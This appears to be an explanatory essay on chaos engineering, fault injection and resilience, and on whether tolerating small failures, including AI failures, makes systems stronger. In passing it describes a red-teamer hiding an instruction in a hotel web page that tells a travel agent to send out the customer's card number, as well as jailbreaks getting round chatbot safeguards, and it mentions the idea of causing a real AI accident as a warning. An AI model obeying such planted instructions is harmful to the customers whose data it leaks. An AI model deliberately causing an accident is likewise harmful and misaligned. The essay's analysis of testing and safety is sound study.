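# Deliberate failure and chaos testing of AI systems: do they improve resilience?

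## What deliberate failure testing is and what resilience means

Deliberate failure testing means breaking part of a working system on purpose, within limits, to see how well the rest keeps working. An engineer shuts down a server, delays a message or corrupts a value, then checks whether the system's users notice. Hardware makers have done this since the 1970s. Large web companies adopted the practice in the 2000s, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, especially language models that carry out tasks using outside software.

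Advocates of deliberate failure testing make a modest claim, that deliberate faults reveal weaknesses ordinary testing misses, and a bolder one, that the system or the organisation running it becomes more resilient. Some engineers and researchers support the bolder claim with what can be called the suppression argument: preventing small failures makes later failures more severe, so a few small ones are worth having. Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the bolder one, because a test can find weaknesses that nobody then repairs.

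### A travel agent whose flight search stops answering

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling outside tools. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent for a flight from Lisbon to Warsaw on Friday and a hotel for two nights. The model produces a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool (flight search) and the details of the query. An ordinary program around the model sends the request to the search service, waits for the reply, and adds it to the text that the model processes next. A request and its reply together are called a tool call. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message for the customer. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, a tool's owner describes what the tool does and which inputs it takes, and any agent program that follows the standard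 can call it.

Now the flight search times out after thirty seconds without returning anything. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, here the unresponsive search service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong as a result, here either a missing list of flights or a flight the model has made up. A failure is a visible departure from the service the customer needs, such as a confirmation for the made-up flight or a non-refundable hotel room in a city the customer cannot reach.

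Many errors never become failures. If the agent repeats the search and receives a proper list, there was a fault but no failure. If it reserves a hotel with free cancellation and reports that flight search is down, the customer has received part of the service, which Avižienis and colleagues class as a partial failure. The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The timeout is a fault for the travel agent but a failure for the company that runs the search service.

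Faults differ in how long they last and how visible they are. A permanent fault stays, a transient one is gone on the next try, and an intermittent one comes and goes. A timeout is easy to see, but a silent fault produces a reply that looks valid and is actually wrong, stale or incomplete, without an error message. For example, a search tool might return last week's prices in the usual format.

A conventional booking program handles a timeout by following instructions a programmer wrote in advance. The model generates part of the agent's response when the timeout happens, and that response can vary from one run to the next under the same fault. An engineer may therefore be unable to find the weakness by inspecting the code.

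### Robustness, resilience and antifragility

David Woods (2015), a systems engineer at Ohio State University, counted four technical uses of the word "resilience", one of them as a synonym for robustness. The difference between the two matters for testing. Robustness means maintaining performance during a disturbance. An agent booking a trip is robust if it switches to a second search service when the first times out and books as usual. Resilience means limiting the damage from a disturbance and recovering from it, even if nobody foresaw it. A resilient agent holds back the hotel payment, resumes the task when the search service returns, discards the stale price it had stored, and avoids booking the same seat twice.

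*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms exactly for groups of software controllers that learn by trial and reward to steer robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power-grid voltage. The study did not test language models, but its definitions carry over to them. Robustness and resilience are both the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. For robustness, the system starts in an ordinary state and the disturbance acts while it works. For resilience, the system starts in the damaged state that a disturbance has left behind, and no further disturbance follows. The study found some systems that recovered well from bad starting positions but failed under persistent noise, and others that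 worked reliably through the noise but could not get out of an unusual position.

Engineers can also measure resilience from a curve of performance over time. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which studies AI systems that manage congestion in power grids, compares the rewards of a disturbed system with those of the same system left undisturbed. The area between the two curves measures the total loss. The paper also counts how many episodes the decline and the recovery each last, because a deep, brief drop and a shallow, long one can enclose the same area but affect users differently.

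*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists a simpler measure for agents that work in steps. Its "multi-step task resilience" is the number of tasks in which the agent recovered by itself from an early error or ambiguity, divided by all multi-step tasks. This formula can make an error-prone agent look more resilient. An agent that goes wrong in 10 tasks out of 100 and recovers every time scores 10%, while one that goes wrong in 50 and recovers in half of them scores 25%. A recovery figure means little without the number of disturbances and the fault-free score, which is the system's result on the same tasks without injected faults.

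All of these measures rest on disturbances that somebody chose or happened to observe. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness, which is the sudden collapse of a system pushed past the range of events it can handle. He is concerned with surprises, events that show operators that their picture of their own system was wrong. No list of injected faults can sample those directly. Woods still thinks small failures are useful preparation, because teams that work through them practise recognising that something is off, coordinating, and deciding which functions to save first. These skills carry over to the next anomaly even when it looks nothing like the last one. His evidence is case studies of human teams in settings such as hospitals and the military, and a language model gets no such practice if its developers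 leave it unchanged between customers.

Antifragile is a stronger word still. Nassim Taleb coined it for things that get better through shocks instead of only surviving them. Suppose the timeout leads the travel company to add a second search service and to block hotel payments until the flight is certain. The company's service is then better than before the outage, and one could call the company antifragile in this respect. But the engineers made these improvements, not the agent. *Defining AI Agents* does include a "reinforcement effect" in its account of resilience, in which the AI system itself learns to prepare for future disruptions. Surviving a fault is not enough to show that an agent does this.

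### From circuit boards to chaos engineering

The oldest form of the practice is fault injection, which means deliberately causing a specific fault to see how the system responds. In the 1970s engineers did this by shorting connections on circuit boards. Later they bombarded hardware with radiation, and then found that software could also inject faults by corrupting memory or intercepting a program's calls to the operating system. Much of the value came from testing error-handling code, which rarely runs in normal operation.

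Amazon applied the technique to a whole organisation. In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, created a programme there called GameDay. Staff usually knew a few months ahead that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when. The organisers then actually cut the power and let staff follow their procedures. Google started a similar programme a few years later.

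Netflix made the practice routine. When it moved its service to rented cloud servers, it expected individual servers to fail and wanted proof that viewers would not notice. Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a tool it had built to switch off randomly chosen servers while they were serving customers, during business hours and with engineers standing by. The company compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway to check that you can still change it. Related tools added delays between services or simulated the loss of an entire group of data centres, though Netflix admitted that much of the collection had yet to be built.

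*What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) reports that Chaos Monkey, which causes failures at random, was the only chaos tool in use when Hochstein joined the company, and that "chaos as experimentation" came later. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), which Hochstein co-wrote, defines the newer approach as experimenting on a distributed system, one spread over many computers, to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions while serving real users. A chaos experiment in this sense injects a fault into a live or realistic system to test a stated hypothesis about normal service, so random destruction alone does not qualify. The hypothesis concerns the steady state, the measured normal behaviour that should survive the fault. Netflix used the number of viewers who start a video each second. If the service that remembers where a viewer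 stopped watching fails, that number should barely change, because the film can start from the beginning.

Not all academic software engineers welcomed the idea. Hochstein's talk opens with a reviewer who rejected a workshop proposed for a 2016 research conference, arguing that accepting it would amount to endorsing the topic. The practice spread anyway, and practitioners use an online statement, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, as a common reference. Its 2019 wording refers to experiments on "a system", without requiring that the system be distributed. The statement also requires experimenters to minimise the blast radius, meaning the most users, data and outside systems that an experiment could harm.

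Under both definitions, the practice is meant to build confidence, but improving the system is not part of it. In both texts, when an experiment uncovers a weakness, someone still has to fix it.

### Load tests, red teams and AI-run chaos tests

Load testing raises demand while every component is healthy, to measure how much traffic the system can carry. A load test of the travel agent might send it a thousand flight requests at once, while fault injection might disable its search tool during a single request. The two methods can overlap. Basiri and colleagues include a surge in requests among the conditions that a chaos experiment may impose, so an engineer can use the same surge to find the limit of capacity or to test a prediction about normal service.

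Red teaming tests a system against an intelligent attacker instead of an accident. A red-teamer might hide an instruction in a hotel's web page that tells the agent to send the customer's card number elsewhere, and keep rewriting it until it works. An accidental fault, such as a search service going down, does not adapt in this way. Avižienis and colleagues put malicious faults in a separate class. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between resilience, which is a return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and security, which also covers avoiding and protecting against attacks. An agent that passes a fault test may still be easy to attack. Some research combines the approaches, though. Li and colleagues, for example, tested their controllers against both random noise and disturbances that an algorithm had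 optimised to do the most harm.

In a third activity, described in the same terms, AI does the testing instead of being tested. ChaosEater, for example, uses language models to plan and run chaos experiments on ordinary cloud software.

### The chain from a test to a more resilient system

For a deliberate fault to leave the travel agent more resilient, five things have to hold, and each of them can fail to.

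1. A weakness exists. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it is usually a dormant fault, one that has not yet caused an error. If the agent already handles every timeout well, another timeout gives its owners some reassurance and improves nothing. The reassurance also goes stale. Engineers at Netflix changed the live system hundreds of times a day, and Basiri and colleagues warn that confidence in past results declines with such changes.

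2. The injected fault exposes the weakness. Suppose the agent goes wrong only when the search dies after it has paid for the hotel. A tester who always breaks the first tool call will never see the problem. The search is still worthwhile, because error handling is where much of the danger lies: Basiri and colleagues cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of errors that were not fatal in themselves.

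3. Somebody repairs it. For an agent the repair may be a new instruction to the model, a change to the program around it, or further training. A failed run does none of this by itself, and a busy company can file the finding and move on.

4. The repair holds against real faults. An agent that has learned to wait out a thirty-second timeout may still accept a stale price without checking it. Li and colleagues, in more than 82,000 experiments, found that neither robustness nor resilience carried over reliably between kinds of disturbance: controllers that tolerated noise in every member's actions could fail when a single member received noisy observations. The people who run a system face a similar gap. The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2011) argued that GameDay drills do not put staff under the mental load that a real outage can.

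5. The test costs less than it saves. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* accepts some short-term harm to customers as the price of realism. Netflix could call its own punctures almost free because a replacement server starts automatically. An agent that buys two non-refundable tickets during an experiment has spent somebody's money.

People sometimes fix weaknesses because they expect a test, before it has exposed anything. Netflix built Chaos Monkey partly to push its engineers to design for the loss of a server, and Amazon warned teams months before cutting the power, which gave them time to remove weak points. An AI agent benefits in this way only if its developers know the test is coming and have time to prepare for it.

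## How preventing small failures can make later ones larger

The argument that suppressing small failures makes later ones larger is older than chaos engineering. Foresters have made it about wildfires, power engineers about blackouts and safety researchers about airlines, but they did not all mean the same mechanism. One is stored load, in which dead wood piles up when crews put out every small fire, so the next fire has more to burn. Another is selection, in which crews succeed mainly against mild fires, so the fires that remain are mostly severe. The third is lost practice, in which people who seldom meet trouble may forget how to deal with it. A forest or a company can suffer from one of these without the others, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

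### Load that builds up between failures

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a fire suppression paradox, in which putting out a fire today lets wood pile up and makes future fires harder to put out. Wood is an example of a load, which is anything that builds up while nothing fails and makes the next failure worse. In software, the load can be dependence on a service. Google has deliberately taken a very reliable internal service offline for short periods because other teams had begun to assume it would never fail.

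Accumulated load alone does not make small failures worth having, as a simple model shows. Suppose load grows by 1 in each period, a failure clears all of it, and the damage equals the load squared. If the system fails every 5 periods, each failure does 25 units of damage, and 20 failures over 100 periods do 500. If better prevention extends the gap to 20 periods, there are only 5 failures, but each does 400 units of damage, for a total of 2,000.

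If damage is proportional to load, both schedules cause 100 units of damage and prevention makes no difference. If damage is load raised to the power k, a system that fails every T periods suffers total damage of N·Tᵏ⁻¹ over N periods. Longer gaps between failures therefore increase total damage if k is above 1 and reduce it if k is below 1, as when a larger fire reaches the same few houses that a smaller one would. If nothing accumulates, every failure does the same damage, so preventing failures reduces the total.

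| What the model assumes | Total damage, failing every 5 periods | Total damage, failing every 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is load squared | 500 | 2,000 |
| Damage is proportional to load | 100 | 100 |
| No load builds up; each failure costs 25 | 500 | 125 |
| Damage is load squared, plus a fixed 100 per failure | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The last row adds a fixed cost of 100 to every failure, however small, to account for effects such as lost customers or engineers' lost sleep. The two schedules then tie, and failing every 10 periods beats both, with a total cost of 2,000. So even where the suppression argument holds, more small failures are not always better.

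The example also assumes that each failure clears the whole load. If each failure clears only half and the system fails every 5 periods, the load settles into a cycle, with 10 units just before a failure and 5 just after. Each failure then does 100 units of damage, so twenty failures do 2,000, which is no better than having a failure every 20 periods that clears the whole load.

Upkeep can also reduce load without a failure. For example, crews can thin a forest or burn the undergrowth on a damp day. If routine upkeep removes 1 unit of load per period, nothing accumulates and there is no longer a case for small failures. Small failures should therefore often be compared with upkeep rather than with large failures. Advocates of the suppression argument also assume that prevention eventually fails. If it held for all 100 periods, there would be no damage, although a failure at the end would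 cause 10,000 units of damage.

Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson (2003), in *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems*, simulated a power grid in which demand rises slowly and random faults knock out lines. The power those lines carried shifts to other lines, which may overload and trip too. After a blackout, the model strengthens the lines that had overloaded, which relieves the strain on them. When the researchers assumed that operators could prevent any outage as long as only a few lines were overloaded, small blackouts in the simulation became rarer, but large ones became more frequent.

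One possible explanation is that the small blackouts had been prompting upgrades. Without them, demand kept rising on lines that nobody had strengthened, and the grid ran closer to its limits. The load in this case was demand relative to capacity, and the repair after a blackout reduced it. If a utility strengthened lines based on forecasts instead of waiting for a blackout, preventing small blackouts would no longer lead to large ones. The paper's warning is also conditional, because some measures in the same kind of model can make blackouts of every size less frequent.

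### When suppression only removes the mild cases

In Kreider and colleagues' simulation of fire suppression, each fire burned in a forest unaffected by earlier fires. Wood saved by suppressing one fire could not feed the next, so the results are not evidence about stored load. The researchers chose this design to isolate what they call the suppression bias. Firefighters can extinguish a slow fire in damp grass but not a fire racing through treetops in a dry wind, so the fires that escape them are disproportionately extreme. This effect is immediate and does not require fuel to build up.

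The researchers generated 1,000 ignitions, each with its own starting day, wind and moisture. They simulated each one under five policies: no suppression, three strengths of ordinary suppression, and a policy that suppressed mild fires less aggressively than intense ones. Crews reached a fire after one hour under the strongest ordinary policy and after four hours under the weakest, and they had almost no effect on fires above a certain intensity. The researchers repeated this at 25 levels of dryness and, separately, at 25 levels of fuel, with 40 replications at each level, for a total of 5 million simulated fires per range.

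Under the strongest ordinary policy, the share of a typical fire that burned at high severity was more than double the share without suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 points on a scale from zero (unburned) to three. Climate-driven drying would take 102 years to raise severity that much in unsuppressed forests. In the fuel simulations, the corresponding increase was 0.22 points, which fuel accumulation would also take 102 years to produce. Fuel accumulation, the best-known mechanism in the suppression argument, was therefore the slow one here, at least at the rate taken from earlier modelling of western American forests.

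However, average severity can rise while total damage falls. Suppose a town has 90 kitchen fires and 10 building fires a year, and its fire brigade prevents 80 of the kitchen fires. The share of building fires rises from 10% to 50%, but their number stays the same. The remaining fires are worse on average, but the town suffers less damage. Kreider and colleagues likewise report that ordinary suppression reduced the total area burned compared with no suppression.

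Suppression did speed up the growth of the burned area as conditions worsened. As the simulated climate dried, the burned area grew by 5.0% a year under the strongest policy and by 1.8% without suppression, so it doubled every 14 years instead of every 39. Crews kept the area very small in mild conditions but lost control in extreme ones, so it rose steeply from a low starting point. Suppression also concentrated the damage, with the largest 1% of fires accounting for 91% of the burned area under the strongest policy, against 4% without suppression. Records from the United States are similar, with 1% of fires accounting for 98% of the area. This supports the model's results for suppressed fires, but there is hardly any unsuppressed landscape against which to check its results without suppression.

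Suppression worked better in another simulation. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* models a Mediterranean landscape, where strong active suppression reduced the burned area by up to about 89%, with little variation between climate scenarios. It also reduced large fires' share of the burned area, which was 82–85% without suppression. An opportunistic strategy reduced the burned area by only 9% in the present climate and 11% in harsher ones. The effect of suppression therefore depends heavily on how well firefighters can control large fires. Kreider and colleagues assumed that crews can do almost nothing against the most intense fires, and a model with more capable crews might not produce the same bias.

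Their results also give a reason to consider which failures an organisation prevents, not only how many. The policy that let mild fires spread and concentrated suppression on intense ones produced less severe fires than leaving every fire alone. The share burning at high severity was 17% lower across the range of dryness and 15% lower across the range of fuel. The researchers concede that such a policy is not always practical or safe, especially near houses, and that it leaves fewer options as the climate dries.

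The same filtering happens in software. If a program retries every request that times out, its users notice only the long outages. This raises the average length of the outages they notice by removing the short ones, so an engineer comparing the averages before and after might wrongly conclude that the retries made the service more fragile. Anyone who claims that suppressing small failures makes large ones worse needs to count the large failures, as Carreras and colleagues did, and not just measure their share of the total.

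### Lost practice in very safe industries

Unlike selection and stored load, which can work without any human error, the third mechanism concerns the people who run a system. In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), René Amalberti, a specialist in human error, argued that trying to eliminate every remaining error and breakdown can backfire in industries such as civil aviation, where the rate of disasters approaches one per ten million events. Operators get little practice at recovering from errors, managers respond to each rare incident with another procedure, and the system becomes rigid. The accidents that still happen come from unusual combinations of events that the procedures do not cover.

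Amalberti's argument is conceptual and applies to a small group of industries. He offered no experiment to support it, and he thought removing errors and breakdowns still made sense in less safe industries. His argument assumes that much of the safety of complex systems comes from operators who make up for errors as they occur, a view he later set out with colleagues in *Errors and Failures* (Gilbert et al., 2010). If that is right, operators in a workplace without errors get no practice at this skill.

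Nassim Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth took the idea furthest in a 2011 essay on political and financial upheaval. They argued that governments that suppress ordinary fluctuations also hide the signs of risk, and that the longer the eventual upheaval takes to arrive, the worse it is. Their examples were the financial crisis of 2007–8 and the uprisings in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, all cases where calm ended in upheaval. To show that suppressing fluctuations raises the danger, the essay would also have to count the calm countries that stayed calm and the turbulent ones that collapsed anyway. It also doesn't measure how much suppression took place, so its examples can't be used to test whether a longer delay makes the upheaval worse.

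*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) reviewed workplace safety research on industries that have few minor injuries but still suffer occasional disasters. A study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 found that construction sites that reported fewer incidents had higher fatality rates, with a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and deaths. Research on airlines similarly found that passengers had a higher risk of death on airlines that reported fewer incidents. The review also cites the 2010 blowout of the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people after six years of supposedly incident-free work.

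The incident counts include only reported incidents, and a manager can discourage workers from reporting a sprained wrist but cannot hide a death. Dekker and Pitzer themselves describe how organisations that reward low incident counts encourage people to suppress bad news. A site run this way would record few incidents and many deaths even if small accidents happened there every day. It would need honest reporting, and tolerating more accidents would not help.

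In their review, Dekker and Pitzer find little support for the belief that minor incidents and major accidents have the same causes, and they use this to criticise companies that try to prevent explosions by preventing slips and falls. But if the causes differ, allowing more slips would not prevent explosions either, which also weakens the argument that preventing small failures makes later ones larger. A small failure is useful preparation only if it involves some of the same equipment, decisions or skills as the large one.

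### How harmless failures breed complacency

Dekker and Pitzer warn that years without an incident can give an organisation a sense of invulnerability. Experiments on near misses suggest that occasional small failures can also make people less alert.

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes, and so feel safer after them. In one of their experiments, students ran a simulated Mars rover for a payoff and chose each day's operations given possible wheel damage. All the students saw data on past failures, but one group also received a paragraph describing near misses, and that group took more risk.

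Surviving a hazard is weak evidence that it is survivable, so some change of mind would be reasonable here. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the calculated probability of failure from the risk people feel, and propose that near misses lower the felt risk even when people know the odds. The finding is directly relevant to the suppression argument because people used information from a harmless failure to justify more exposure.

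How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In a later hurricane experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who did not read about one. The difference disappeared when the description of the near miss included vivid bad news.

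These are mostly short exercises in which participants read a description and make a choice, and people do not always behave the same way outside the laboratory. In *Close encounters*, Dillon recalls a field study of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha spared South Carolina and hit North Carolina, and researchers tested whether the false alarm had made South Carolinians less willing to evacuate for Hurricane Fran soon afterwards. They found no such effect. Organisations can also influence how staff see near misses. According to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA’s tragedies*, a study that Peter Madsen co-wrote found that people at NASA recognised near misses more often when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and stressed the project's importance.

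In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a known weakness. Rubber rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Starting with the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of these rings, although the design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, concluded that the remaining safety margin was sufficient, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. As shuttles kept returning safely, they came to accept more damage as normal. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed, and all seven astronauts aboard Challenger died.

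Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers recorded the damage, analysed it and discussed it in formal reviews, and each review made the next flight easier to approve. They were not hiding the damage or knowingly breaking rules. This is a single case, reconstructed with knowledge of how it ended, so it cannot show how often small failures mislead organisations. It does show that seeing small failures is not enough to make an organisation safer, since people at NASA saw them for more than four years.

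### What separates a useful small failure from a warning ignored

In the grid model, engineers strengthened the overloaded lines after each blackout, whereas at NASA they flew the same joint again. This difference explains most of the disagreement over the suppression argument. Its advocates are right when something accumulates, when damage grows faster than the load, and when the small failure or the repair that follows it reduces the load. Its critics are right when people survive a failure, leave its cause in place and conclude that the system is stronger than they had thought. In the load model, this corresponds to a failure that doesn't reduce the load, followed by a decision to run closer to the limit.

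The reason a failure stayed small also matters. A fire that starts on a damp, still day is unlikely to grow large, and a fire crew can know this in advance. A booster joint that leaks a little might have leaked a lot if the day had been a few degrees colder. Both failures look minor afterwards, but only the fire was minor by design. Letting accidents happen and waiting to see which ones stay small is therefore much riskier than causing a failure with limits set beforehand.

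Another advantage of a deliberate test over a tolerated accident is that engineers who have stated a hypothesis in advance cannot easily reinterpret a bad result as acceptable when no one was harmed. NASA's engineers reinterpreted the damage as acceptable after it appeared.

Anyone who argues that preventing small failures in a particular system, including an AI agent, will make later ones larger should be able to say what builds up in the meantime. Foresters can measure fuel per hectare, and grid engineers can compare demand with capacity. Lost practice is harder to measure, but an organisation can time how long its staff take to recover from a staged outage and check whether that time increases as real outages become rarer. If nobody can say what is building up, the default should be to prevent the small failures too.

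## The case for and against tolerating small AI failures

Between an AI system's failures, errors may build up in the developers' picture of the world in which the system works. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, use this idea to argue for an antifragile approach to AI safety. A group of philosophers concluded that safety measures can do harm by postponing a disaster until AI is more powerful. A few people would cause a real AI accident to frighten governments into acting, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy opposes. All of these positions rest mainly on argument. The nearest experiments concern inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a language model to misbehave during training so that it misbehaves less afterwards.

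### Errors in the developers' picture of the world

Jin and Lee model an AI system as moving through a series of situations and choosing an action in each. Each action earns a reward, which can be negative, and affects the probability of each possible next situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V is the average total reward it earns.

The developers never see the real environment directly. They work from a perceived environment, in which they may underestimate how often a rare event happens or how much harm it does. Write V for a policy's value in the real environment and V† for its value in the perceived one. The developers pick the policy with the highest V†, written π†, while the policy with the highest V is π*. The robustness gap is what this choice costs them:

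Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

Suppose the travel agent's developers compare two policies. The agent can pay for the hotel at once, which they estimate is worth 10 points per trip, or wait until the flight is certain, which they estimate is worth 9 because some rooms will sell out. But the flight search sometimes fails just after the agent pays for the hotel, and the wasted bookings reduce the true value of paying at once to 2. The true value of waiting is 8. The developers choose to pay at once, so the robustness gap is 8 − 2 = 6.

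Jin and Lee prove that the gap has a minimum size under three conditions:

1. People judge the truly best policy about right: V(π*) and V†(π*) differ by at most ε. In the example, ε is 1.
2. They misjudge the policy they chose: V(π†) and V†(π†) differ by at least c, here 8.
3. In the perceived environment, the chosen policy looks better than the truly best one by at most δ, here 1.

The gap is then at least c minus the sum of the other two:

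Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε)

In the example this gives 8 − (1 + 1) = 6, which equals the true gap. The proof splits the gap into three differences, which in the example are (8 − 9) + (9 − 10) + (10 − 2). The last difference is the large misjudgement, and the first two can offset at most ε + δ of it. If a policy looks only slightly better than a safe alternative and people have badly misjudged it, choosing it leaves them worse off by almost the full size of their misjudgement.

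The bound is correct, but a developer can hardly use it, because c measures a mistake that the developer has not noticed. Jin and Lee adapt theorems from earlier work to show that large mistakes are possible. If there are only two situations or a single step, the gap is always zero. With at least three situations and two steps, "one can construct" a perceived environment whose best policy is catastrophically bad in reality. One can also construct an accurate perceived environment for the same problem, which makes the gap zero. The theorem therefore shows that a harmful misperception can exist, but not how often real developers hold one.

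Jin and Lee go further and call such catastrophes inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. Their better evidence is that security researchers dismissed several kinds of attack on AI systems as impractical until somebody demonstrated them, and that users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards.

Jin and Lee account for small failures only when they follow the gap over time, not in the bound itself. Developers update their understanding when they learn of a new attack or an unexpected event, and the paper averages the gap over all periods so far. A system is antifragile if this average falls and fragile if it rises. Under this definition, improvement from any source counts. If the travel company's developers read the search provider's outage records and change the policy, the gap shrinks without a failed booking.

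A running average can also hide a decline in performance. If the gap is 10 in the first period, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, the average falls from 10 to 6 to about 5.3, even though the gap doubles between the second and third periods. Nobody can compute the best policy for the real world, so anyone who measures the gap has to compare the system with a substitute, such as the best policy in a detailed simulation.

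Jin and Lee's practical proposals are moderate. They want "recoverable failures" in simulated or small-scale environments. If a test can only run live, they want user consent and a fallback. They would also keep traditional safeguards, repeat tests at set intervals, and create a public register of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software. Their proposals are close to chaos engineering and do not require anyone to tolerate accidents among users.

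Their claim that systems lose abilities when nothing challenges them is weaker. A model whose parameters stay fixed does not lose abilities between uses. It can become outdated as the world changes, and its developers can damage one ability while training another. Both are good reasons to test it again, but a lack of failures causes neither problem.

Jailbreaks are a difficult case for the view that small failures strengthen a system. Developers have patched many jailbreaks in language models, but new ones keep appearing. Jin and Lee call this "whack-a-mole" and blame it on separate rounds of training that each fix known weaknesses. They want each failure to trigger a broader improvement, perhaps automatically, but concede that designing methods that produce steady improvement is an open problem.

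### Safety measures that postpone a disaster

Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and let her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it seems wrong to hand her the chalk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that work on AI safety may be chalk. Their argument has four premises:

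1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you should not take it.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible and present it as a puzzle, asking readers who reject it to decide which premise to give up. They also say the argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't produce more powerful burglars, so the second and third premises fail in such cases.

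A footnote in Cappelen and colleagues' paper defines an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they note that some other definitions would also work and that the choice is delicate. Under this definition, their argument compares a disaster with a bigger disaster, so it does not directly support letting AI systems have small accidents early. An AI travel agent that books the wrong hotel has not failed in this sense, and preventing its mistake would make a later disaster worse only if it led people to build or release more powerful AI.

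The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose AI grows more powerful every year, so a first failure in year n does n² units of damage, and only the first failure counts. Better safety lowers the chance of failure in each year. The table shows the average damage if the danger lasts forever and if it ends after ten years, perhaps because people find a lasting fix or stop building such systems.

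| Chance of failure each year | Average damage if the danger never ends | Average damage if it ends after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 190 | 19.1 |
| 1% | 19,900 | 3.6 |

If the danger never ends, failure is eventually certain, and every improvement in safety makes the average outcome worse. If the danger ends after ten years, cutting the yearly risk of failure from 50% to 10% is still harmful, but cutting it to 1% leaves about a 90% chance that no failure ever happens, and the average damage is lower than at either 50% or 10%. The argument can therefore count against mediocre safety measures even when failure isn't certain, but it doesn't count against very good ones, provided the danger ends.

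Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get good enough. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. And even if safety improved as fast as danger grew, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be. These worries are reasonable, but the paper doesn't quantify them. They rule out success only if the danger keeps growing and nobody stops it, and the paper leaves for later work the possibility that people choose not to build very powerful AI.

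Another reply is that people learn from the first failure, though in Cappelen and colleagues' account they learn from a serious one. A climber who drops a few feet may shrug it off, while one who breaks an ankle changes her approach. This account conflicts with Jin and Lee's hope that small, recoverable failures will teach enough, and it fits the near-miss studies, in which a lucky escape made some people bolder.

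Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make each climb end worse, they also make a series of climbs worse. This argument depends on one climb having no effect on the next, which anyone who thinks climbers learn from earlier climbs would deny. Their more persuasive argument is that organisations apply lessons slowly, and that AI may change faster than people can learn from each incident.

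Cappelen and colleagues also consider a case where focusing on the first failure gives the wrong answer. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier but reduces total deaths, so one should obviously save it. They accept this, but reply that the future of AI is less fixed. An early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and preventing accidents might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. Either reply could be true, but neither follows from the four premises. Someone would have to show that early disasters lead to precautions, and that these precautions save more people than the disasters kill.

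People could try to limit the damage from failures instead of preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues warn that such measures might spread out the timing of failures, making both very early and very late ones more likely. If a failure in year n does n² units of damage, one that is certain to come in year 5 does 25 units, while one that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average, although the average date is the same. But they concede that these measures may also make late failures less harmful, just as a climber with handles fixed to the rock can climb higher but may be hurt less if she falls, because she can grab one on the way down.

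A deliberate fault test can lead a company to add safeguards or to take more risk. For example, a travel company's engineers might respond to a test by capping what their AI agent can spend during an outage, which limits the loss if the agent fails. But if the agent passes and the company gives it a larger budget without new limits, a later failure could lose more money.

### Causing a real accident as a warning

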